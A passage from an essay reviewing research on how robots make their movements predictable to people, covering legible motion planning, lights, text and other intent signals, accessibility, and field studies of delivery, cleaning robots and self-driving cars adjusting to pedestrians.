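Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two measures with videos of three characters: a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head they cropped out so that his gaze wouldn't reveal his target. Each character reached for one of two objects that stood close together. It moved either directly toward the target or in an arc that bent away from the other object. The researchers recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs.

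Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well the two matched on a scale from 1 to 7. The direct reach scored 0.8 points higher than the arc on average. Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. Wrong guesses scored zero, and right ones scored more the earlier they came. The arc averaged 6.75 and the direct reach 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were in the direction the formulas predicted, but they were small. The choice of path explained about 2% of the variation in each case.

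HERB was an exception. Its arc was more legible than its direct reach, as the theory predicted, but people found the arc at least as predictable. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One expected it to reach from the side so that its big hand wouldn't knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching, which a robot in a lobby full of strangers can hardly do.

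People in these experiments only watched. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, also reports a study in which people shared a workspace with a real robot. Legible motion led to more efficient and fluent teamwork than predictable motion, which did better than motion planned only to reach the goal without a collision. Most of the benefit came from making the motion predictable. The participants were working with the robot, so they had more reason to follow its movements than a passerby has.

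### When exaggeration goes too far

In the formula for two goals, a wider arc always makes the true goal more probable, so a computer that keeps improving the score will widen the arc without limit. Real observers would eventually suspect that the robot had broken down or was going somewhere else. The formula can't represent this suspicion because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list.

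Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore cap the cost of the path, C(path), at β. They call the permitted range a "trust region" because the model's predictions about observers can be trusted only inside it. To find out where it ends, they tested seven values of β by showing people a dot moving toward one of two goals. The lowest value allowed only the direct path, and the highest, β = 320, allowed a huge arc. They had usable answers from 297 people, each of whom saw one path.

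Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then stopped rising. The researchers had expected it to fall with the largest arcs, but it did not fall significantly. Individual scores showed that people who saw the largest arc tended either to answer almost at once or to wait until the dot had nearly arrived. This may explain the result, since the score then measured little of what they thought in between.

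The researchers then showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal and say how confident they were. Correct and confident answers were more common with the ceiling at 40 than with the direct path or the huge arc. People who saw the huge arc were also much more likely to think the dot was going to neither goal. A delivery robot that swings too far left in the lobby could seem to be heading for the elevators.

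The value of 40 applies only to that dot and those two goals. Engineers would have to find a new upper limit for each kind of place, which Dragan and Srinivasa list as an unsolved problem.

### Whether people get used to a robot's motion

People who wrongly predict a robot's movements can perhaps learn to predict them correctly. This also matters to supporters of rules, who rely on bystanders to learn something about the robot too. Dragan tested how much people learn from watching in her thesis.

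In one study, 25 people watched videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table and were told to try to learn how it moves. Before and after this training, they looked at a picture of HERB about to reach, watched three possible movements and picked the one they had expected. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. It was highest, at 84%, for bottle positions they had seen in training, and it did not improve for unseen positions at the limits of the task.

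Those movements already looked fairly natural. Dragan then changed the cost function so that HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, unlike a person. A new group started at 34% accuracy, about as good as guessing, and reached only 48%. When the old, natural movement was among the choices, slightly more people picked it than picked the movement they had just watched 13 times. Showing 21 examples did not help, and with 29 examples people did worse.

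A further test with 16 people measured how this learning affects behavior. They stood as close to the real robot as they could while still feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After the training they moved 7.35 inches (about 19 centimeters) closer on average, and half of them then stood too close. Dragan concludes that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer, because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

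The conditions favored learning because people studied one task, in a sensible order, with nothing else to do, whereas pedestrians get no such training. Residents who live with a robot for months see many more movements, but these results give little reason to think that repetition alone will make an odd way of moving predictable. Engineers do better to start with movements that people already partly expect.

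### Where the observer stands

The original method assumes that the observer can see the robot's exact position at every moment, but a real person sees it from one side, perhaps with a pillar in the way. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), give the example of a robot arm that bends to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle. Someone sitting opposite sees the bend clearly, but someone standing beside the robot can barely make it out.

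They solve this by scoring the path as it appears in the observer's field of view, like a drawing on a pane of glass in front of the eyes. From the side, the more distant bottle appears higher up, so the robot raises its arm to show that it is reaching for that one. If something hides the robot for part of the way, the robot moves fairly straight behind the obstacle and exaggerates its path only where the observer can see it.

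Online tests supported both changes. In one, with 94 usable answers, a dot passed behind a screen with a small window. People recognized the dot's goal more quickly and confidently when its path led past the window than when the planner ignored the screen. In another test, with 196 answers, people watched from the side. The path planned for that view did better than one planned for an all-seeing observer. The difference was larger for a simulated robot arm, where 44% of people guessed the goal correctly with the adapted motion and 20% with the original.

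Even 44% is poor, since random guessing would be right half the time with two bottles to choose from, as in the researchers' main example. The researchers accept that from some viewpoints no arm movement may be clear enough, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

People in public places watch a robot from several sides at once, a difficulty these tests left out. In the lobby, a swing to the left is obvious to a receptionist sitting between the doors, but to a visitor on a bench along the left wall, the robot mainly seems to be getting closer. A planner could average over the viewpoints of everyone it detects, though the resulting path might not be especially clear to any of them.

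### Plans that "predict themselves"

People may know a robot's goal and still not know what it will do next. A hotel guest can see that a robot is going to clean the whole floor but not which room it will enter after this one. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, apply the same kind of model to sequences of actions. A plan's "t-predictability" is the probability that someone who knows the overall task and has seen the first t actions will correctly predict all the others:

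P(remaining actions | task, first t actions)

The planner looks for the highest-value plan that completes the task. It has more freedom than a planner that must reveal a fixed goal, because it can also choose an ending that is easy to guess. In one example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts with target 5, after which people will expect target 4 but can't be sure of the order of the other three. Starting with target 1 makes the route longer, but 2, 3, 4, 5 is then the obvious order for the remaining targets.

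In an online experiment, 200 people watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the rest of its route. The model's estimates correlated closely with how often they were right (0.87, where 1 would be perfect). After seeing one target, people predicted the rest better when the robot had planned for an observer who had seen one than when it took the shortest route. Planning for an observer who had seen two targets also improved predictions after two, but the robot's strange opening moves confused and annoyed many people, and some called it "misleading".

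The researchers also ran an in-person test with 14 people. An autonomous robot drove to five targets, and each participant steered a small toy robot by phone to disable the sensors at the last three before the autonomous robot reached them. Participants succeeded more often when the autonomous robot's first move revealed the rest of its route than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the more predictable robot. The group was small, however, and unlike most people on a sidewalk, the participants had practiced, knew the task and could succeed only by watching the robot.

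Fisac and colleagues extend the idea to movement through space. To be predictable, a robot choosing between two passages should take the narrower one, because it leaves fewer ways to continue. A pedestrian coming the other way with a stroller would probably prefer that the robot take the wider passage, even though that would make it less predictable.

### What the planner has to get right

All these methods start from a list of things the robot might be doing. That list can be complete when the only options are two bottles on a table, but not on a street. The window cleaner needed to know whether the robot was about to pass or was waiting for help, neither of which is a place. The mathematics can handle such cases in principle. Dragan's 2017 overview describes extensions from goals to a robot's priorities, such as how aggressively a self-driving car drives, and reports that people judge a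 robot's confidence from its timing. An engineer could therefore add "about to pass" and "waiting for help" to the list and look for a way of slowing down that distinguishes them. But the engineer would have to think of these possibilities first, and passersby may interpret the robot's behavior in ways that aren't on the list.

Having more possible goals can also leave the robot with no useful way to bend its path to show which one it is heading for. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since bending either way suggests one of the others. The destination may also be the wrong thing to show. Goyal and colleagues argue that a pedestrian in a hallway needs to know which side the robot will pass on, and their hallway experiments support this.

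They also object that earlier work assumed observers were fully attentive. Many pedestrians are texting, talking or carrying something. Planners can allow for inattention by raising λ, but the lobby example suggests that this would require much larger detours, and large detours made people doubt that the dot was going to either goal.

No single cost function could have matched the expectations of all HERB's observers, because they disagreed about what an efficient reach would look like. The cost function can also bring the robot closer to objects than people expect. When Dragan and Srinivasa added a penalty for coming near obstacles, the legible path still passed much nearer to an obstacle than the predictable one, because the detour made the goal clearer. If the obstacle were a person, a strict minimum distance would have to limit the detour.

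Researchers are still developing the method, mostly with robot arms. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a test in which 15 people shared control of an arm with its software to reach one of two neighboring objects. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), a learned model can adjust how clearly a reach shows the robot's intent, but so far only in simulation and without human observers.

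Other researchers doubt that exaggeration is the best way to show intent. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles and, by movement alone, make their choice as clear as possible to someone across the table. The participants hardly exaggerated their paths, except in some cases where one bottle partly blocked the other. They took longer, about 750 milliseconds instead of 650, opened their hands earlier and often changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above.

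The researchers then built these habits into a simulated arm and showed 96 videos of it to 30 people, who stopped each video when they thought they knew the target. The score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better. Plain motion scored 0.533. Exaggeration alone scored worse, at 0.629, while a slower reach with a changed grip scored 0.460. Using all the habits together, including exaggeration, scored best, at 0.444.

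Kebüde and colleagues suggest that the flat screen and single camera angle may have hidden the exaggeration, which fits the findings on viewpoint. But they also cite earlier work with similar results. One study found straight movements clearer than curved ones, and a comparison by Bodden and colleagues (2016) found that simple and straight movements could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. The evidence for legible motion is strongest when the observer has a good view and the robot has only a few possible goals. A sidewalk robot has no grip to change, so its designers can use only its path and speed to show intent, unless they add a signaling device.

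## The case for lights, words and other signals

A driver who wants to turn left switches on her indicator rather than swinging out early to show where she is going. Some designers think robots should likewise use an explicit intent signal, such as a light, a line of text or a gesture. A signal requires no detour, and it can come before the robot moves. It can also express things other than direction. A screen could have shown the window cleaner the words "waiting for help", or even the rule the robot was following.

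In return, people have to notice the signal and understand it, and the robot has to do what it announced.

### Comparing signals on one robot

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They filmed it at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian and starting to move. Within each situation, the robot's basic path stayed the same and only the signals changed. Spot signaled with its body by leaning or pointing its arm toward a turn, stretching forward before advancing, and bowing, crouching or sitting to let someone go first. Lights on an attached display showed that it was turning or yielding. Text and a synthetic voice used the same phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT" and "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING".

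The team made 78 clips of about ten seconds and recruited 210 people online to watch ten clips each. After each clip, participants guessed the robot's next action from six options, then rated their confidence in the answer and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

Without a signal, about 14% of predictions were correct. Body motion raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, voice to 82% and text to 88%. Adding a second, matching signal to text, voice or lights did not improve accuracy, although people were most confident (about 6.1) when two such signals agreed. Contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body leaned left, lowered confidence, but not below its level without any signal. Differences in trust were small and not statistically significant.

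The text and voice signals nearly gave participants the answer. Someone who has just read "TURNING LEFT" and sees "Turn Left" among the options only has to match the words. Supporters of signals can reply that this is why a robot should use words, but the 88% then mostly measures whether people can read a display they have agreed to watch. The researchers had also enlarged the display in the videos and used a diagram to introduce participants to the signals beforehand. Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may overstate how well text and voice work, since on a street they have to contend with noise, visual clutter, poor viewing angles and different languages. Body motion was also at a disadvantage, because nobody had optimized it for legibility with methods like Dragan's.

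The results without a signal may matter more for bystanders. These viewers did no better than chance, which is about 17% with six options. Yet their average confidence was about 4.7, above the midpoint of the scale, so they evidently had an expectation, and it was usually wrong. A pedestrian who knows she can't tell what a robot will do may slow down or keep her distance, but one who is confident and mistaken has no reason to. With body motion, people were right three times as often as without a signal but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. A company that asks passersby whether they understand its robot could therefore get a misleading answer.

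### Turn lights without an explanation

People can misread a robot's turn signals, even though turn signals on cars are familiar. A group at the University of Texas at Austin put strips of yellow LEDs on the sides of a robot that shares hallways with students, expecting the signals to need no explanation. In a pilot study with 13 people, some took the blinking side as the robot's intended path, while others took it as an instruction about which way they should go.

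In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) then tested whether people could learn what the light meant by seeing it in use. A participant and the robot started at opposite ends of a hallway 17.5 meters long and 1.85 meters wide and had to pass each other. In the conditions with lights, the robot began to blink when the person was 7 meters away. It changed lanes at 2.75 meters, which was too late for most people to react to the movement itself. The researchers had noticed that people tended to keep to their right, so they made the robot always move to the same side of the hallway as the person. They counted a conflict when one or both had to stop, or when the person swerved at the last moment.

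For half the participants, the robot also changed lanes once at the far end of the hallway, long before the two met. The researchers call this a passive demonstration, because nobody draws the person's attention to it or explains it. Each of the four conditions had ten participants, and these are the numbers who came into conflict with the robot:

| | No turn light | Turn light |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
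| One demonstration | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The light barely helped people who had never seen it used, but a single example made it work for most of them. The researchers designed the encounter to produce conflicts, so the table doesn't predict how often they would occur in an ordinary hallway. The groups were also small. Still, one example seems to have helped more here than 13 did in Dragan's training study with the unnaturally moving arm. A turn light is probably easier to learn because it means the same thing at every turn.

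Bystanders may not see a signal demonstrated even once before they have to interpret it. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unclogging Our Arteries* that to demonstrate the signal first, the robot has to recognize that it is meeting someone new and have an opportunity to show them. A robot coming around a corner has neither the time nor the room to do this. Only people who see the same robots every day would learn the signal without any special effort by the robot.

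An experiment in a virtual factory also suggests that people learn quickly, though it is hard to tell how much the signal helped. In *It's your turn!* (2021), a robot arm stopped work and signaled to its human partner to take over, using a light, a gesture, both or neither. Between 20% and 40% of participants understood at once in the first round, and between 70% and 85% in the second. Only the group that saw both light and gesture stood out. The group without a signal did about as well as those who saw only a light or only a gesture, so much of the improvement probably came from knowing the task.

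Baraka and Veloso (2018), in *Mobile service robot state revealing through expressive lights*, make a stronger case for lights. They designed light animations for CoBot, a robot that runs errands on several floors of a building, and found that the animations helped people understand what it was doing. Fernandez and colleagues object that participants interpreted the lights in a video and didn't have to get past the robot. In both projects, people had to understand only one robot. *Human-Robot Communication*, an analysis of light signals, finds that robots use the same combinations of light features for different operating states, and that color is a poor way to convey information. A pedestrian who has learned what one company's blinking light means could therefore misread another's. Almost any convention will do if every robot follows it, which is the point Hayek made about driving on the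 left or right.

### Arrows on the floor and faces on screens

An arrow on the floor needs less learning than a blinking strip because it points to where the robot is about to go. Hart and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Shrestha and colleagues, whose robot projected an arrow onto the floor as it crossed people's paths. The arrow conveyed the robot's direction effectively when the robot met someone in a hallway. The Texas turn lights failed in a similar situation, but they were on a different robot and the encounter was designed to cause conflicts, so the two results don't establish that arrows are better.

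Direct comparisons of projections with lights come from research on self-driving cars, and they mostly measure what people like. Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, showed videos of six displays to focus groups of 12 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. A light bar that pulsed when the car was yielding got the best average rank, at 2.25. Text and a pedestrian symbol came next, and a projection showing where the car would stop was fourth, at 3.42. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that favored projection when a car encountered several pedestrians at once. *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021) likewise collected ratings and found a strong preference for two light strips over one. None of these results show which signal helps people predict a vehicle's or robot's behavior most accurately.

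People also show each other where they are going by looking there. To find out how much this matters, two of Hart's colleagues practiced looking one way while walking the other, then walked toward people in a busy student building. An observer recorded 116 encounters. When the walkers looked where they were going, 30% of the encounters ended in a bump, a brush or a hasty sidestep, compared with 49% when they looked the other way.

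The team then put a monitor on the front of its robot, showing a head that turned 16.5 degrees toward the lane the robot was about to enter. In the same kind of hallway test, 8 of 16 people came into conflict with the robot when it used the head, compared with all 11 who met it with turn lights. Nobody had seen a demonstration, so people seem to already have some understanding of gaze. The robot signaled at only 4 meters this time, which gave people less time to respond and may explain some of the remaining conflicts. The flat screen may also have contributed, since a face in a picture can seem to look at every viewer, an illusion known as the Mona Lisa effect.

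### Telling people why a robot has stopped

Most of these signals show where a robot is going, but *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one meant to explain why a robot has stopped. Researchers in Sydney built a white box on wheels that looked like a delivery robot and drove it up to a puddle with leaves in it, where it stopped as if it could not tell whether it was safe to continue. A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open. Anyone who bent down and looked inside saw the robot's view with the puddle highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help. Two hidden researchers operated everything.

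In 15.5 hours at three places on a university campus, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. They looked through the peephole first in 27 cases. Most then told the robot it could go ahead, but a few cleared the leaves or pushed it. Nearly everyone who learned what the problem was seems to have given a sensible answer. Ten of the people interviewed said they trusted the robot more for admitting it was unsure, and one trusted it less.

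The figure of 27 out of 29 covers only people who helped. About 13,000 people walked past during the study, based on the researchers' traffic counts. The vast majority never looked inside, and many didn't notice the robot. The researchers had avoided a spoken request because earlier work found that people considered it impolite for a robot to ask for help aloud. When few people stopped, the researchers added a flag that waved and pointed, and later a two-note beep. The beep made more people look up but didn't bring many more to the peephole.

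Interviews with 21 people who noticed the robot and walked on help explain this. Nine did not realize that it needed anything. Some had taken the waving flag for a greeting or the beep for a warning not to bump into the robot. Another nine understood that it was in difficulty but left it alone, most often because it belonged to someone else. Three were in a hurry. The peephole worked as an explanation, but the flag and beep failed to lead these people to it. Like the QR code on the Pittsburgh robots, the peephole informed only people who were curious enough to come close.

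### The dispute over displays on cars

Designers of self-driving cars have argued for years about whether the cars need external displays to replace a driver's nod or eye contact. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on the subject and found that researchers still disagree.

Opponents argue that pedestrians judge a car by its speed and braking, so displays are unnecessary. They also worry that displays compete for people's attention and that pedestrians will rely on them too much. Supporters reply that a display can correct a misreading of the car's motion and can convey more than "stop" and "go". Experiments support both sides, depending on the method. Displays usually do well in virtual reality, while tests with physical prototypes give mixed results. *Virtual Urban Field Studies* (2024) mentions simulations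 in which displays significantly reduced the risk of collisions, but also growing evidence that pedestrians rely mainly on the car's movement to decide whether to cross.

Tran and colleagues think it is more useful to ask when displays help, whom they help and which kind to use. On when they help, *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that pedestrians look for explicit cues from drivers when a vehicle's movement is ambiguous, as in slow traffic. A sidewalk robot is nearly always in slow traffic, so the argument for signals is stronger for robots than for cars, although there is less evidence. Only 28 of the publications cover goods vehicles of any kind, from trucks to delivery robots.

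The reviews that Tran and colleagues compared largely agree that a vehicle should describe itself and not give orders. "Stopping" is better than "Walk", because several pedestrians may see the same message and it may be safe for only one of them to cross. This can be hard to get right. In the Texas pilot, some people read an order into a light that was only meant to describe the robot. Spot's "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING" is also ambiguous, since it could describe what the robot expects someone to do, give that person permission, or name the place.

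The signals on real vehicles are much simpler than those in research papers. Light bars are popular partly because they are easier to build than projections and several pedestrians can see them at once (*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, 2024). Waymo's robotaxis have a roof dome that can warn of a crossing pedestrian or tell cyclists that a door is about to open. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's movement. Among delivery robots, Coco's have lights, flags and operating sounds, while Kiwibot and Serve Robotics have added eyes, emojis or other displays. These displays make the robots more likable but may do little to show where they will turn next.

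Regulation further limits the choice of signals. National rules for self-driving vehicles deal mainly with lamps that show pedestrians that a car is driving itself, but not what it will do. The international standards body ISO is drafting a separate series, ISO 4448, for sidewalk robots. Tran and colleagues recommend requiring every vehicle to use the same small set of signals, while allowing extras. They compare this to turn signals, which began as an optional supplement to hand signals. Regulators now fix the color and blinking rate of turn signals but let manufacturers choose the shape.

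### Whom the signals miss

Even a universal light would not help a blind pedestrian. For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people about robots, including some who had met delivery robots on the street. One man in San Francisco heard something between bursts of traffic noise, and then his cane touched a moving box. He had to feel it with his hand to tell that it was probably making a delivery. Another participant was uneasy because nobody was with the robot, so she didn't know whether it would stop. A woman with low vision walked into one when the sun was in her eyes. She worried less about getting hurt than about a robot breaking her cane, which she needed to get around safely.

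All 17 wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. Wheeled robots especially need one. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) reports that 18 people could hear a four-legged robot's stomping from farther away than a wheeled robot's continuous hum, even against loud background noise. An added sound, like the one electric cars make at low speed, might help people locate the quieter robots but would give no other information about them.

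People may also not know whom a beep is for. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of a suitcase-shaped robot that guides blind people, one participant expected travelers in a busy station to mistake a beep for somebody's phone, and wanted the robot to say "AI suitcase is passing through". Speech can also carry more detail. Participants in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), some of them blind or with low vision, liked to hear what the obstacle was and then how to move around it. Most preferred a rough distance to an exact number. However, these people were using the robot, so they had reason to listen to it. On a street with several talking robots, the voices could drown out the traffic sounds that blind pedestrians depend on.

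One of Bhat and Zhao's participants did not know whether to treat a robot like a car and wait for it. If she is supposed to do anything unusual around a robot, she said, "it needs to become standardized common knowledge, or it needs to tell me." At present she can't rely on a public rule or a signal.

Deaf pedestrians have difficulty with spoken signals. Xu and colleagues had 32 people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing, cross a virtual street in front of a self-driving car that stopped for them. Without a visual signal, participants took an average of 7.1 seconds to step into the road after the car began to slow down. This fell to 6.4 seconds with a light bar and about 6 seconds with a light bar and text or a symbol. Spoken messages made people trust the car more and feel safer, but did not make them cross sooner. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for about 5 seconds,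 compared with 3.3 seconds for hearing participants. Most of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants wore hearing aids or implants, so the study may overstate how well speech works for people who hear nothing at all.

The focus groups wanted cars to use several kinds of signal at once. A dyslexic person could then rely on the light, a color-blind person on the text and a blind person on the sound. An extra signal is most useful to someone who has missed the first one. Matching signals did not make predictions about Spot more accurate, but those results are averages for people watching clips at home, so they are weak evidence about this benefit.

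There is hardly any evidence for other groups. Tran and colleagues counted 30 publications that focus on age, 11 on disability and 10 on culture. Small children can't read "TURNING LEFT", and a tourist may not understand it written or spoken. Symbols don't require reading, but their meaning can vary between cultures. Xu and colleagues put their display on the robot's front because pedestrians tend to look there, but people behind the robot can't see it. The pedestrian who nearly ran into the back of a braking delivery robot in England would have needed a brake light, and perhaps more warning than that.

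Some people can perceive a signal but cannot act on it. One of Bhat and Zhao's participants had heard of cases where neither a guide dog nor a delivery robot would move aside for the other. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites an incident in which a robot blocked a curb cut, the short ramp between the street and the sidewalk, and kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the road. A screen reading "WAITING" would have been accurate and easy to understand, but it would not have helped her get out of the road, because she needed the robot to move.

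## The case for mutual adjustment between robots and passers-by

A person standing on that curb cut would have seen the wheelchair user coming and stepped aside, and she would have known from the first step that the way was about to clear. Some researchers think people in public predict each other mostly by making a small movement, seeing how the other person responds, and moving again. On this view, a robot has to take part in this exchange to be predictable.

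Some researchers who film robots in public hold this view, as do some engineers who build social navigation systems, the software that steers robots among moving people. Many of the researchers work in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make everyday activities, such as queuing or crossing a road, recognizable to one another. They go through short clips moment by moment to see who moved first and how the other responded.

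Stepping aside prevents a collision and, as Brown and colleagues argue, also signals the other person to adjust in turn. The meaning of that signal depends on timing. A robot that slows down as a pedestrian approaches seems to be letting her go first. If it slows down a second later, after she has stopped for it, it seems to be turning down her offer to let it pass. A rule or on-screen message that suits the first situation may therefore not suit the second.

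Supporters of rules could reply that a rule can depend on what people do, such as "Stop when somebody comes within two meters." But the recordings show that a robot can react to people at every step and still confuse them.

### Who makes room on the street

Pelikan and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of video of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. They placed some of the orders themselves to follow a robot from the shop to the customer. Earlier research had focused on people who help robots or attack them. In these recordings, people mostly paid the robots little attention but still moved out of their way.

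Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost to let a robot through. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a lamppost, turned sideways and lifted a bag. A worker putting traffic cones around an open basement door outside a restaurant pulled a trolley back as a robot approached. The robot stopped, turned right and started forward, so the worker pulled the trolley in further. The robot then swung briefly left before making a wider turn to the right, and the worker moved the front of the trolley too. The worker had to wait until the robot had passed to place the second cone. All this took about ten seconds.

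Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work" and conclude that people on the street effectively grant the robots passage. They add that making room for a robot doesn't mean accepting it. Accommodation normally implies some give and take, but the robots did little in return. When the window cleaner made room, for example, the robot only slowed down.

The pedestrian who nearly ran into the braking robot had also been adjusting to it by matching its speed from behind. When the robot set off again, the pedestrian moved left as if to overtake, then walked away to the right when it stopped again at a crossing. People can evidently adapt to a robot's pace without knowing anything about its software, but they can't anticipate a stop that has no visible cause.

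### Cleaning robots at an airport

The airport study shows what happens when people make room and the robot responds badly. Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high. In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are crossing a hall when a robot stops directly in their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived. Everyone stops. The robot stays still for a few seconds, so one group goes around it to the left and the other to the right. The robot then starts moving again, into the new path of the mother and child, and the mother has to pull the child along to get past in time.

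A simple rule could have produced this sequence, whatever the robot's software was actually doing. Under that rule, the robot would stop when someone was in front of it and go when the way was clear. The mother and child cleared the way by walking around the robot, so it would have moved off as the rule required. But the rule treats each moment separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that they walked around the robot because it had stopped. A person in the robot's place would have seen them going around and waited until they were past.

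In another clip, three people wait in line at a café and a robot heads for the gap between the first and the second. They widen the gap for it. The robot stops and wiggles from side to side while they stare at it, and the second person makes even more room. Its steering wheel spins all the way right, then all the way left. The robot then turns and goes around the line instead, so the third person has to move too. The people adjusted to the robot three times, but this doesn't seem to have affected what it did.

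The robot also needed to recognize a queue, so better timing alone wouldn't have been enough here. People can see that those lined up at a counter are waiting for service and that there is nowhere to go beyond them. Outside a toilet, a robot set off between a couple and their bags, and they had to snatch the bags out of its path. At a gate, a robot was cleaning without trouble until passengers from an arriving plane came out around it, and a cleaning supervisor had to drive it away by hand. Brown and colleagues conclude that robots need some understanding of who is with whom and what a place is for. They also want robots to make their own activity recognizable. For instance, a robot waiting for an elevator should position itself so that people can see it is waiting.

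The researchers picked out 40 noteworthy moments and transcribed 22, favoring those that showed the problems most clearly, so the clips show how encounters go wrong but not how often. The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the people running them considered them a success. Brown and colleagues reply that small frustrations add up, and that the robots manage only because cleaners supervise them, take over when the robots come too close to people, and prefer to run them at night. The researchers also expect the disruption to grow with the number of robots. The runner who filmed the cluster of Coco robots in Chicago still joked about it, captioning her video "Run route was crowded this morning," according to ABC7 Los Angeles.

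Delivery robots in an office building gave a similar impression. Abe and Colombino (2024) used video to compare how people there acknowledge each other in passing with how they treat the robots. They found very little mutual engagement, although people often seem at first glance to treat the robots as social beings. They attribute this to the robots' limited bodily and social presence. The field studies are therefore better evidence that people adjust to robots than that mutual adjustment works, since the robots in them hardly adjusted in return.

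### A bus that could not adjust gently

Adjusting also takes time and room. At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a city bus driver braked sharply but still hit the robot, and that standing passengers fell. The transport company said up to nine people were injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, also attributes the collision to the robot.

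Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of the lighting after dark, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

The driver had good reason to expect the crossing to stay clear, because a public rule required it. When the robot broke the rule, the driver braked as fast as the bus allowed, and the braking hurt people. Two pedestrians who misjudge each other at walking pace can try again, but a bus driver usually gets one attempt. Supporters of rules can fairly say that wherever vehicles are fast or heavy, people need to know what will happen before they start adjusting to each other. The rule did not help here, though, because the robot misread the signal.

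### Self-driving cars that yield and confuse people

A vehicle can also follow the rules and still surprise people. In 2023 Brown and two colleagues published a study of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, most of it by enthusiasts trying out self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the clips. A family of four is standing at the curb of a residential street with no marked crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

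Stopping for people at the curb is lawful and cautious. The family understood the stop at once and answered clearly, but the car didn't act on their answer. After 11 seconds they reasonably concluded that it was waiting for them after all.

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States, where many intersections have a stop sign on all four sides and the driver who arrived first goes first. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the cars stop as they should but then take very long to decide whether to go. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car, and stop again. The rule doesn't cover how long to hesitate, and other drivers take hesitation as a sign that the car is giving way. Pelikan, who worked with Brown on the project, says human interaction has no "time-out mode". Other people will interpret a vehicle's stop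 even if it stopped because it was uncertain.

Self-driving cars can mislead people even by keeping a safe distance. A Vice article about Brown's earlier work describes a driver who mistook the gap between two of them for a polite invitation to merge. The cars were only keeping the distance their software required.

Enthusiasts' videos probably overrepresent odd moments, and the software in the 2023 study is now old. But Brown was still describing the trouble at intersections in 2026, and the airport robots behaved much like the car that stopped for the family.

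### Five controllers in one corridor

Field recordings can't show whether a more responsive robot would have done better, because nobody could change the robots' software. Goyal and colleagues at the University of Michigan varied the software in an experiment. They built a corridor 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long out of room dividers and had 45 people, mostly students in their early twenties, walk back and forth in it. Participants imagined that they were factory inspectors and put colored stickers on a pad at each end. A Stretch 2, a wheeled robot made by Hello Robot, always drove in the opposite direction, so it met the participant head-on each time. Each participant completed five trials, and the robot used a different controller in each one. A trial lasted about 80 seconds and included six trips through the corridor.

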